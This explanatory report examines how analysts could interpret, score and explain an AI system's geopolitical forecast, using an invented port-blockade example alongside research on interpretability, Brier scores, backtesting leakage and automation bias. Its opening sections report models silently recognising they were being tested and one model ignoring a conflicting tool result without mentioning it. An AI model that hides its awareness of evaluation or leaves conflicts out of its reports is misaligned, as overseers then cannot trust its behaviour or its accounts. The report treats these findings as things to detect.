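These descriptions have already helped researchers find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

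In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. An operator should watch for the same problem if a language model writes up simulation results, because the model may report a different probability from the one the simulation produced.

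But some claims in the descriptions are made up. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true statements, so an operator cannot assume that a fluent description is correct.

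The researchers could measure errors only in claims about the input, because they could check those against the original text. If a description of the port forecast mentions minesweepers and no document does, the operator knows the detail is wrong. If it says the model predicts that A will back down, the operator has no text to check it against. To test this claim, the operator could rewrite the description to say that A will not back down, convert both versions into activations with R, and add the difference to the model's own activations. The probability of a blockade should then rise. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar edit to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked about half the time.

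Some related systems answer direct questions about activations. This may be more convenient for an operator, but in the same study, rewording a question could shift these systems' scores by about 10% either way. A direct question can also suggest an answer. An operator who asks whether the recall influenced the model may get a confident yes that has little basis in the activations.

Verbal descriptions could improve the operator's other tests. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the descriptions can reveal that it has detected one even if its written reasoning does not mention it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. These percentages are useful for comparing prompts, but they do not measure how strongly the model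 "believes" anything. A blockade appearing in 27% of the descriptions in the port case does not mean that the model gives a blockade a 27% chance.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word that the model is ready to use but may never write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that Claude can report on these patterns when asked and use them to work on a problem without writing anything down. In the port case, the pattern for "bluff" might be active although the word appears nowhere in the answer. That would be a useful lead, but much more of the model's processing happens outside these patterns, where the model is less able to report it, and the factors behind the 27% could lie there.

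### The turn to practical uses

For years, many researchers in this field hoped to explain a neural network completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has dropped that as its main aim and now favours specific problems on which it can measure progress. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

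Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

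One reason for the change is the growth of unwritten reasoning mentioned earlier, which makes internal evidence more valuable. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. These investigations often depend on finding which factors led a model to act as it did. An operator who asks what led a model to estimate 27% has much the same question, so tools built for such investigations may be useful for forecasts too. They have not yet produced a standard procedure for analysts.

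### What an operator could learn about the port forecast

No published study appears to have traced the internal workings of a language model as it made a geopolitical forecast. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models information about a conflict as it stood at successive dates and asked them for probabilities, but it analysed only their written responses. Two researchers extracted the probabilities from those responses by hand.

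The closest political work on model internals is about elections. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) trained probes to recognise associations with political parties in a model's activations, and used them to predict how people would vote. The predictions were better than those from the model's token probabilities in many but not all countries. Predicting how a population divides among known parties is quite different from estimating the chance of a rare event. The forecasting study with the Al Jazeera questions probably covers some international affairs, but its probes estimate whether an answer is right without explaining how the model reached it.

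An operator would therefore have to adapt methods from other fields. These invented findings show what each could add.

| Method | Possible finding | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Answers like "no blockade" here are right about 60% of the time, not 73% | Which facts the forecast depends on |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature for naval exercises is active | Whether that feature affected the number |
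| Attribution graph | The recall raises the number through features for war preparations | Why the model paid more attention to the recall than to the fuel shortage |
| Intervention | Suppressing the recall features lowers the average from 27% to 16% | Whether the recall makes a real blockade more likely |
| Verbal description | The text mentions a possible bluff by A | Whether the activations represent a bluff or the description is wrong |

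The intervention would be the most informative of these. In the earlier document test, removing both reports of the recall lowered the probability to 14%. If suppressing the internal features lowered it to 16%, that would support the conclusion that the model relied on the recall. The operator should also suppress an unrelated group of features of similar strength. If that lowered the probability just as much, the original result might reflect general damage to the model.

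### Five obstacles

The most obvious problem is the length of the input. According to Anthropic, interpreting a graph in 2025 took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of tens of words. Suppose the port model receives 60,000 words of reporting, and a 50-word prompt takes three hours to interpret. If the effort grew in proportion to length, explaining the forecast would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, but the forecast expires in 90 days.

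Probes need much less computation for long inputs, but averaging across tokens can dilute the evidence. A 200-word report on the reservists would supply only about 0.3% of the tokens in a simple average. The loss may be smaller in practice, because later activations carry information from earlier text and some probes learn to give more weight to certain tokens. An operator would still need to test a probe on inputs as long as the real ones, since good results with five news articles may not hold for longer inputs.

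Tracing is harder still when the probability comes from many runs. An attribution graph explains one token in one response, but the operator may have calculated the 27% by averaging 20 responses with different reasoning. If the number is a sampled frequency, it comes from 1,000 accounts, each containing hundreds of choices. A graph of the final token could also be accurate but unhelpful, for example if it shows only that the model copied "about 27%" from two lines earlier. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features in a typical graph have obvious roles, such as indicating that the answer should be a number.

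One way around this is to trace the model's immediate answer, if it is close to the answer the model gives after full reasoning. If it isn't, the operator would have to find and examine the sentences in the reasoning where the estimate rose.

Every method also leaves part of the model's activity unexplained. If a verbal description accounts for 70% of the variation in some activations, it doesn't follow that it accounts for 19 of the 27 percentage points. The missing 30% might have no effect on the forecast, or it might include the deciding factor. Error nodes in an attribution graph raise the same problem. An operator can report how much an intervention changed the probability, but should not present a reconstruction score as the percentage of the forecast explained.

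Expert labour is the obstacle that AI seems most likely to reduce. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that automatically groups and labels the features in attribution graphs. The software found a "Dallas Texas" group when an open model from Meta was given the Dallas question, and intervening on that group cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. But the graph also contained many weak groups with labels about other states, which hardly affected the answer. Someone still has to recognise which groups matter, or at least check an AI system's selection by intervening on the model.

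AI agents can also do more of the investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent to find out why a deliberately flawed model behaved badly, and it succeeded more often when it could read verbal descriptions of the model's activations. An AI platform also ran the experiments in the forecasting study, with human feedback and review. An agency could use an agent to run hundreds of interventions overnight, but an analyst who does not understand the method would still struggle to answer for the result, because the agent's report would itself need an explanation.

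Limited access to the model may rule out these methods. All of them need activations, and most interventions need control of the model while it runs. Many suppliers provide only text, and sometimes token probabilities. Outsiders can study open-weight models more freely. Anthropic (2025) released software for tracing them, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a collaboration to make verbal descriptions available for open models. But a graph from an open model doesn't explain a closed model's forecast, even if both models give 27%.

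An agency with the weights on a classified government server may still be unable to examine the model's internals. The supplier might encrypt the weights or forbid staff to record activations. The supplier's researchers might understand the model best but lack clearance to see the prompt. The agency would also need the matching probes and autoencoders on the same network, and new ones whenever the supplier changed the model. Training a confidence probe requires many past questions with known answers. The probes for the GLM models each used 11,835 responses to 3,945 questions. No agency could assemble nearly that many questions about blockades, so most of the training questions would have to concern other events.

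The results would need protection as well. Verbal descriptions sometimes repeat the input word for word, so a description of the port forecast could reveal the secret report on the reservists. The agency would have to classify the description at least as highly as the documents it came from.

When an agency buys a system, the contract could give cleared staff the right to record activations and run interventions, and require the supplier to deliver updated tools with each new version. If the supplier refuses, the agency can use an open-weight model for forecasts it must be able to investigate, provided the model forecasts well enough. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on changing the inputs and comparing the outputs.

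## Checking the probabilities against what happened

An operator who can't see how a system works can still check its forecasts against what happened. In the invented port case, the operator records the 27% probability on the day the system gives it, waits 90 days and notes whether a blockade happened. With enough forecasts, the operator can find out whether the system's probabilities match how often events happen, whether it gives higher probabilities to the events that occur, and whether it is more accurate than the analysts. These checks don't show why a forecast went wrong, and for rare events a useful record takes years to build up.

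### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(f − o)²

where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

If A blockades the port, the 27% forecast scores (0.27 − 1)², or 0.533. If A doesn't, the forecast scores 0.27², or 0.073. An analyst's 60% forecast would score 0.16 with a blockade and 0.36 without one. Only an average over many forecasts can show which forecaster is better.

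Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is 27%, forecasters who report 27% can expect an average score of 0.197. If they report 10% to sound reassuring, they can expect 0.226, and if they report 50% to be safe, 0.25. Counting how many forecasts fell on the right side of 50% gives them no such incentive, because it treats 27% and 1% as the same answer.

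The average score combines calibration with discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases apart. Statisticians separate them like this:

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of forecast events that happened. The forecaster can't change uncertainty. To find the other two terms, the operator groups the forecasts by their stated probability and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between these rates and b. Calibration error is the average squared difference between these rates and the stated probabilities.

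In this invented example, three systems forecast the same 100 events, and 30 of them happen.

| System | Forecasts | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Y | 10% for 60 events, of which 6 happen, and 60% for 40 events, of which 24 happen | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Z | 30% for the same 60 events and 90% for the same 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

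X and Z have the same score, but Z is much more useful. The operator can treat Z's 30% as 10% and its 90% as 60%, which turns Z into Y. No such correction can improve X, because X gives every event the same probability.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A system that forecasts the rare events perfectly, but gives only the average rate for the others, scores 0.125 (lower is better). A system that gives only the average rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, scores about 0.1. An agency that ranked systems by their average score could therefore buy the one that was worse at forecasting rare events such as blockades.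 It should score rare events separately and compare the result with the score from always forecasting their average rate.

### How well people forecast

Intelligence agencies have seldom kept such scores, partly because their analysts rarely use numbers. A Canadian unit was an exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside their division judged the outcomes. The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as

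0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts' discrimination removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. In a simpler version that used only the unit's own scale, a forecast of 25% became 10%. A change like that could reverse the decision about the $25 million fuel shipment, which was worth sending only if the probability of a blockade was above 25%. But Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to make this adjustment without first studying their own records. An overconfident language model would need its forecasts made less extreme.

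The good score leaves out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. Including them as partial or unknown outcomes raised the score to 0.090, which is still good. The operator in the port case could also face an ambiguous outcome if A's coastguard stopped merchant ships and called it a customs inspection. Most of the events forecast were also much more common than blockades, since an uncertainty of 0.240 means that either 40% or 60% of them happened.

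A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose verbal probabilities the researchers could translate into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

The US intelligence agencies' research arm paid for forecasting tournaments. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others. Accuracy was linked to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability, and working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The best performers became known as superforecasters, and AI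 researchers now often use them as the human standard.

Many of the agencies' written reports contain no numbers, which makes it harder to tell whether tournaments or markets are more accurate than the reports. Stastny and Lehner compared the US intelligence community's internal prediction market with its reports by having analysts read each report and estimate the probability it implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates were closely correlated with the analysts' own opinions, so the study may have measured the analysts' accuracy rather than the reports'. The analysts' own forecasts after reading the reports were slightly more accurate than the market.

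### AI systems against expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast public questions about as accurately as the best people. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasts of events that have not yet happened. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of violent incidents, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

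That projection was slightly too cautious. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

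The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this objection in spring 2026 and added that those superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and without teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The clear human lead it described on market questions has since disappeared.

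Its point about copying is still relevant. When the researchers included market prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5 repeated the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were given, so the result doesn't show that people are ahead of AI systems. But an agency asking about a secret report on A's reservists has no market price to give the system, and a system that depended on one would do worse.

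Metaculus, a forecasting platform, prevents this kind of copying by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 between ten professionals and ten bots on the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones could not win a bot its place. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the score is

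100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the spring 2026 contest, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer contest, they averaged −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither gap between the bots and the professionals was statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 41%, and −0.26 means about 49.9%. Individual professionals still have a slight advantage, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

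An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Winning a contest is weaker evidence of accuracy than a team comparison, because the most accurate forecaster doesn't always win. Paleka and colleagues explain that contestants can improve their chance of first place by betting on the outcome of one major event, such as an election, and making all their other forecasts fit that guess.

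Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised systems. Researchers still need to learn how well this holds for other types of question, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An official deciding whether to send warships as escorts needs a conditional forecast of how they would change the chance of a blockade.

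An operator can't assume that an agency's system has the same accuracy as these public ones. It may use an older model or have no access to the internet, and much of its evidence will be secret. The questions also differ. Just over half of those in an early ForecastBench set came from a database of armed conflict, but they followed a few templates, such as whether the number of incidents in a country would rise. The public results are a good reason to test an AI system seriously, but the agency still has to score its own system's forecasts.

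### What Raven Sentry's 70% measured

At least one military warning system has a published accuracy figure. US forces in Afghanistan used an AI system called Raven Sentry to warn of insurgent attacks. It drew on unclassified data such as weather, news reports and records of earlier attacks. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College reported in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that the system's accuracy had reached 70% by October 2020. The Economist explained that when the system rated an attack as likely, one followed about 70% of the time. Spahr considered the system about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster.

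On that definition, the figure is the share of warnings that came true. It doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. Suppose the system gave 100 warnings and attacks followed 70 of them. If there were 100 attacks in total, it missed 30%. If there were 700, it missed 90%. The published figure would be 70% in both cases.

The figure also needs to be compared with how often attacks happen anyway. If insurgents attacked somewhere in the warned area in 60% of all weeks, a system that was right 70% of the time would add little, but if they attacked in only 2% of weeks, 70% would be impressive. The size of the area and the length of the warning period matter for the same reason, since an attack somewhere in a province within a month is much easier to predict than an attack on one town tomorrow.

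The 70% figure also does not show that the system's probabilities were calibrated. The Economist gave 80% to 90% as an example of what the system might call likely. If the system's warnings carried those probabilities and attacks followed 70% of them, it was overconfident. Even so, Raven Sentry is useful evidence that a warning system can work outside a laboratory. Attacks in Afghanistan were frequent enough to produce a record within months, an advantage that the port system lacks.

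### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a system often gives a 5% chance of a blockade, but the true rate in those cases is 10%. The difference matters to an official, because a $7 million shipment of fuel that would prevent $100 million of losses is worth sending at 10% but not at 5%. To detect the error, the operator needs about

n = [ z₁ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

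forecasts. Here p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ is the true one. The operator accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct claim, which makes z₁ 1.645 in a one-sided test, and wants an 80% chance of catching the error, which makes z₂ 0.842.

n = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300)² / 0.05² ≈ 0.611² / 0.0025 ≈ 149

The operator therefore needs about 150 independent forecasts. If the system's claim were correct, the operator would expect 7 or 8 blockades among them, compared with 15 at the true rate. If the system makes a new 90-day forecast for each of ten ports every quarter, collecting 150 forecasts takes almost four years.

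The forecasts probably won't be independent either. If A's navy threatens one port in a region, it may threaten the others too. With ten forecasts each quarter and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the operator needs 2.8 times as many forecasts (1 + 9 × 0.2) as it would if the outcomes were independent. That raises the number from 150 to 420, which would take more than ten years.

The operator can collect outcomes faster by including other events to which the system gives 5%, such as strikes or coups. But this can hide errors that cancel out. If the true rate is 10% for half of the events and zero for the other half, the average is 5% and the system looks calibrated. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. About 74 independent forecasts are enough to show that a claimed 27% is really 15%.

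An explanation doesn't reduce these numbers. Even a faithful account of how the system reached 5% can't establish that 5% is the right frequency.

### Tests on past events

Because waiting for outcomes is slow, developers often test systems on events that have already happened, a method called backtesting. They might ask a model to forecast the rest of 2023 as if it were 1 March of that year. The risk is leakage, in which information from after that date reaches the model.

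The most obvious source of leaked answers is the model's training text, which may describe the outcome. Searches can also leak answers, even when limited to earlier dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, articles about the city's virology institute appeared prominently, probably because today's search engine ranks them highly in light of the COVID-19 pandemic. The choice of questions can leak an answer too. Suppose a developer in 2025 tested a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution made at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset trivial.

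A partial leak can inflate a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome. The Brier score then becomes

(1 − w)² × honest score

Suppose analysts test the port system on a past blockade that did happen, and it would have forecast 27% without any memory of the crisis. A vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 63.5%. The system's score improves from 0.533 to 0.133, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome for certain.

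Developers often check whether outcomes have leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on events before and after the data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so no outcome could have leaked. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their training data covered more of the period leading up to them. A developer using the usual check would have mistaken this difference for leakage.

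Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge. A developer also needs an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before any of the test events. Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models with suspicious gaps, at the dates they tested. A backtest can therefore be useful evidence if the developer has a good reference.

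A good explanation would help reveal some forecasts that use later knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's written reasons into separate claims and checks the date of each. If a forecast supposedly made in March cites an agreement signed in June, the operator has found a leak. But a model can use later knowledge without mentioning it, and the models in the study of simulated ignorance did so with few visible signs. The safest test is still to record forecasts before the events and never revise them, as the practitioners in The Cipher Brief recommend for human judgments.

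### When the forecast or the world changes the outcome

A warning that prevents an event can look like a mistake. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of a blockade in each of 100 crises, and 60 blockades would follow if nobody did anything. Governments act on the warnings and prevent half of the blockades. Only 30 happen, so the system appears badly overconfident. Its average Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. If the developer lowers its forecasts to 30% to match the outcomes, governments may stop responding, and the 30 blockades they had been preventing may happen.

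The operator should record what officials did after each forecast, because their response may have changed the outcome. Scoring only the crises in which they did nothing avoids part of this problem, but those crises were probably less serious. If an explanation shows that the 60% depended on A loading its warships with supplies for a long operation, analysts can later look for evidence that A was preparing a blockade. They still can't observe what A would have done if officials hadn't responded.

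A system may also have earned its good record under conditions that no longer exist. For example, it might have learned from twenty years in which A's president always backed down at sea, and then A gets a new president. The system's scores will reflect the change only after it has made several bad forecasts. An explanation is most valuable in this situation, because an analyst who knows that the 27% depends on the old president's behaviour can question it the day he leaves office. The operator also has to start a new record when the supplier replaces the model, since the old scores are for a different system.

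Adversaries can cause such a change deliberately. If insurgents had learned that Raven Sentry predicted fewer attacks in bad weather, for example, they could have waited for rain before attacking. An operator who saw an explanation listing weather as a major factor would have known that insurgents might exploit it, but not whether they had learned of it. To find that out, the operator would have needed other intelligence, such as a report that the insurgents were changing their plans.

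## Giving the explanation to analysts and decision-makers

An operator who has traced and tested a forecast still has to explain it to the analysts who use it and the official who acts on it. Even a faithful explanation may not improve their decisions. In some experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice, including when it was wrong. Explanations helped most when people could use them to check the answer quickly.

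### Trust and correct reliance

Trust is how much people believe in a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Correct reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without improving reliance.

An agency can measure how much analysts rely on AI forecasts by giving them some with known faults. In a hypothetical test, analysts review 100 forecasts like the one in the port case. Twenty contain a planted fault, such as counting many copies of one news story as separate reports.

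| What analysts see | Sound forecasts accepted (of 80) | Faulty forecasts accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| The number and a persuasive explanation | 72 | 15 | 77 |
| The number and an explanation that makes faults visible | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation increases correct decisions from 72 to 77, so a manager who saw only that total would adopt it. But it also increases over-reliance, because analysts accept 75% of the faulty forecasts instead of 60%. If one faulty forecast could send warships into a confrontation, the agency might be better off without the explanation. Counting how often analysts accept the output would also mislead the manager, because they accept 76 forecasts whether they see the number alone or the best explanation.

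Much of the research measures trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate, but explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Other factors can matter more. In a Vienna project they describe, residents trusted a carbon footprint calculator mainly because researchers, not a company, had built it, and the details of the calculation made little difference.

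### When explanations improve decisions

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

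Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

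On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

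For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for whichever answer the AI recommended, including the wrong ones. The same risk applies to language models, which can write a sensible paragraph in support of either 27% or 60%. When the AI was unsure, the researchers also tried adding the case for its second choice. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because they knew the answer was doubtful but not which answer was right.

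Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases and the highlighting changed with the AI's confidence, compared with 57% when they saw the confidence alone. An agency that asks analysts which display they like could easily choose one that doesn't help them.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found conditions in which explanations do help. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, usually with 80% accuracy. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where finding the route alone took much more effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

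The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", gave the same route as the highlighting but were no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also relied on wrong answers less when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

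A wrong route in these mazes always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Nobody can look at a 27% forecast of a blockade and see that it should be 15%, but an analyst can check parts of the explanation by eye. For example, the operator can show the analyst the repeated news stories side by side, with the shared sentences highlighted, or put the model's count of warships next to the count in the satellite report. These take seconds to check, while three paragraphs about A's intentions could take as long to check as a new assessment would take to write.

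Another approach is to make people think before they see the explanation, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice, and in which participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Experiments on security tasks

Intelligence analysts have training and responsibilities that online volunteers lack. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) came closer to their work with an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. A label described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, but nobody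 received an explanation of the advice itself.

People changed their answers more often when the label described the adviser as well tested. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for the most familiar. These figures include changes for the better, so they are not error rates, but they suggest that a minister who has read a little about AI may defer to it more than one who knows nothing about it.

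In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

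Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the analysis included all of those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from participants who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change, and the real rate of under-reliance could be much lower.

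Relying too little on a system can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the label described the adviser as well tested, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the labels. This comparison can't establish that training caused the difference, because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, a short description of a system's testing may be useful to trained analysts if the tests covered the kind of event they are assessing. A label based on forecasts of protests could give them unjustified confidence in a forecast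 of a blockade.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared styles of explanation for people who investigate cybersecurity alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts, four for each style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm.

| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
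|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| The AI's confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The last two styles had similar accuracy, with no statistically significant difference. Participants read the short reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. One senior analyst valued the third style for showing "how much I should care".

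This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and half the participants were students. Every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security software. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire that measures how much people trust the system, and the published results don't separate correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

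The third style is easy to provide in the port case because the operator has already run the document test. It showed that removing the two reports on A's naval reservists lowers the model's estimate from 27% to 14%. An analyst can use that result to decide which reports to investigate.

### What intelligence analysts need to know

Interviews can reveal needs that an experiment with mazes would miss. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* argues that analysts must be able to explain the evidence for a claim and the reasons for a decision. They therefore need an explanation of the system's output and enough access to check its goals and constraints. In the port case, the system might search only for reports that mention A's navy. An analyst who can see that constraint will know that the forecast leaves out A's coastguard, which could also stop merchant ships.

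Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) interviewed analysts who work on criminal investigations. They sorted the analysts' statements into themes and used the themes to design explanations for Pan, a prototype assistant that retrieves information in response to questions. They described the work as preliminary and planned to test the prototype with intelligence analysts.

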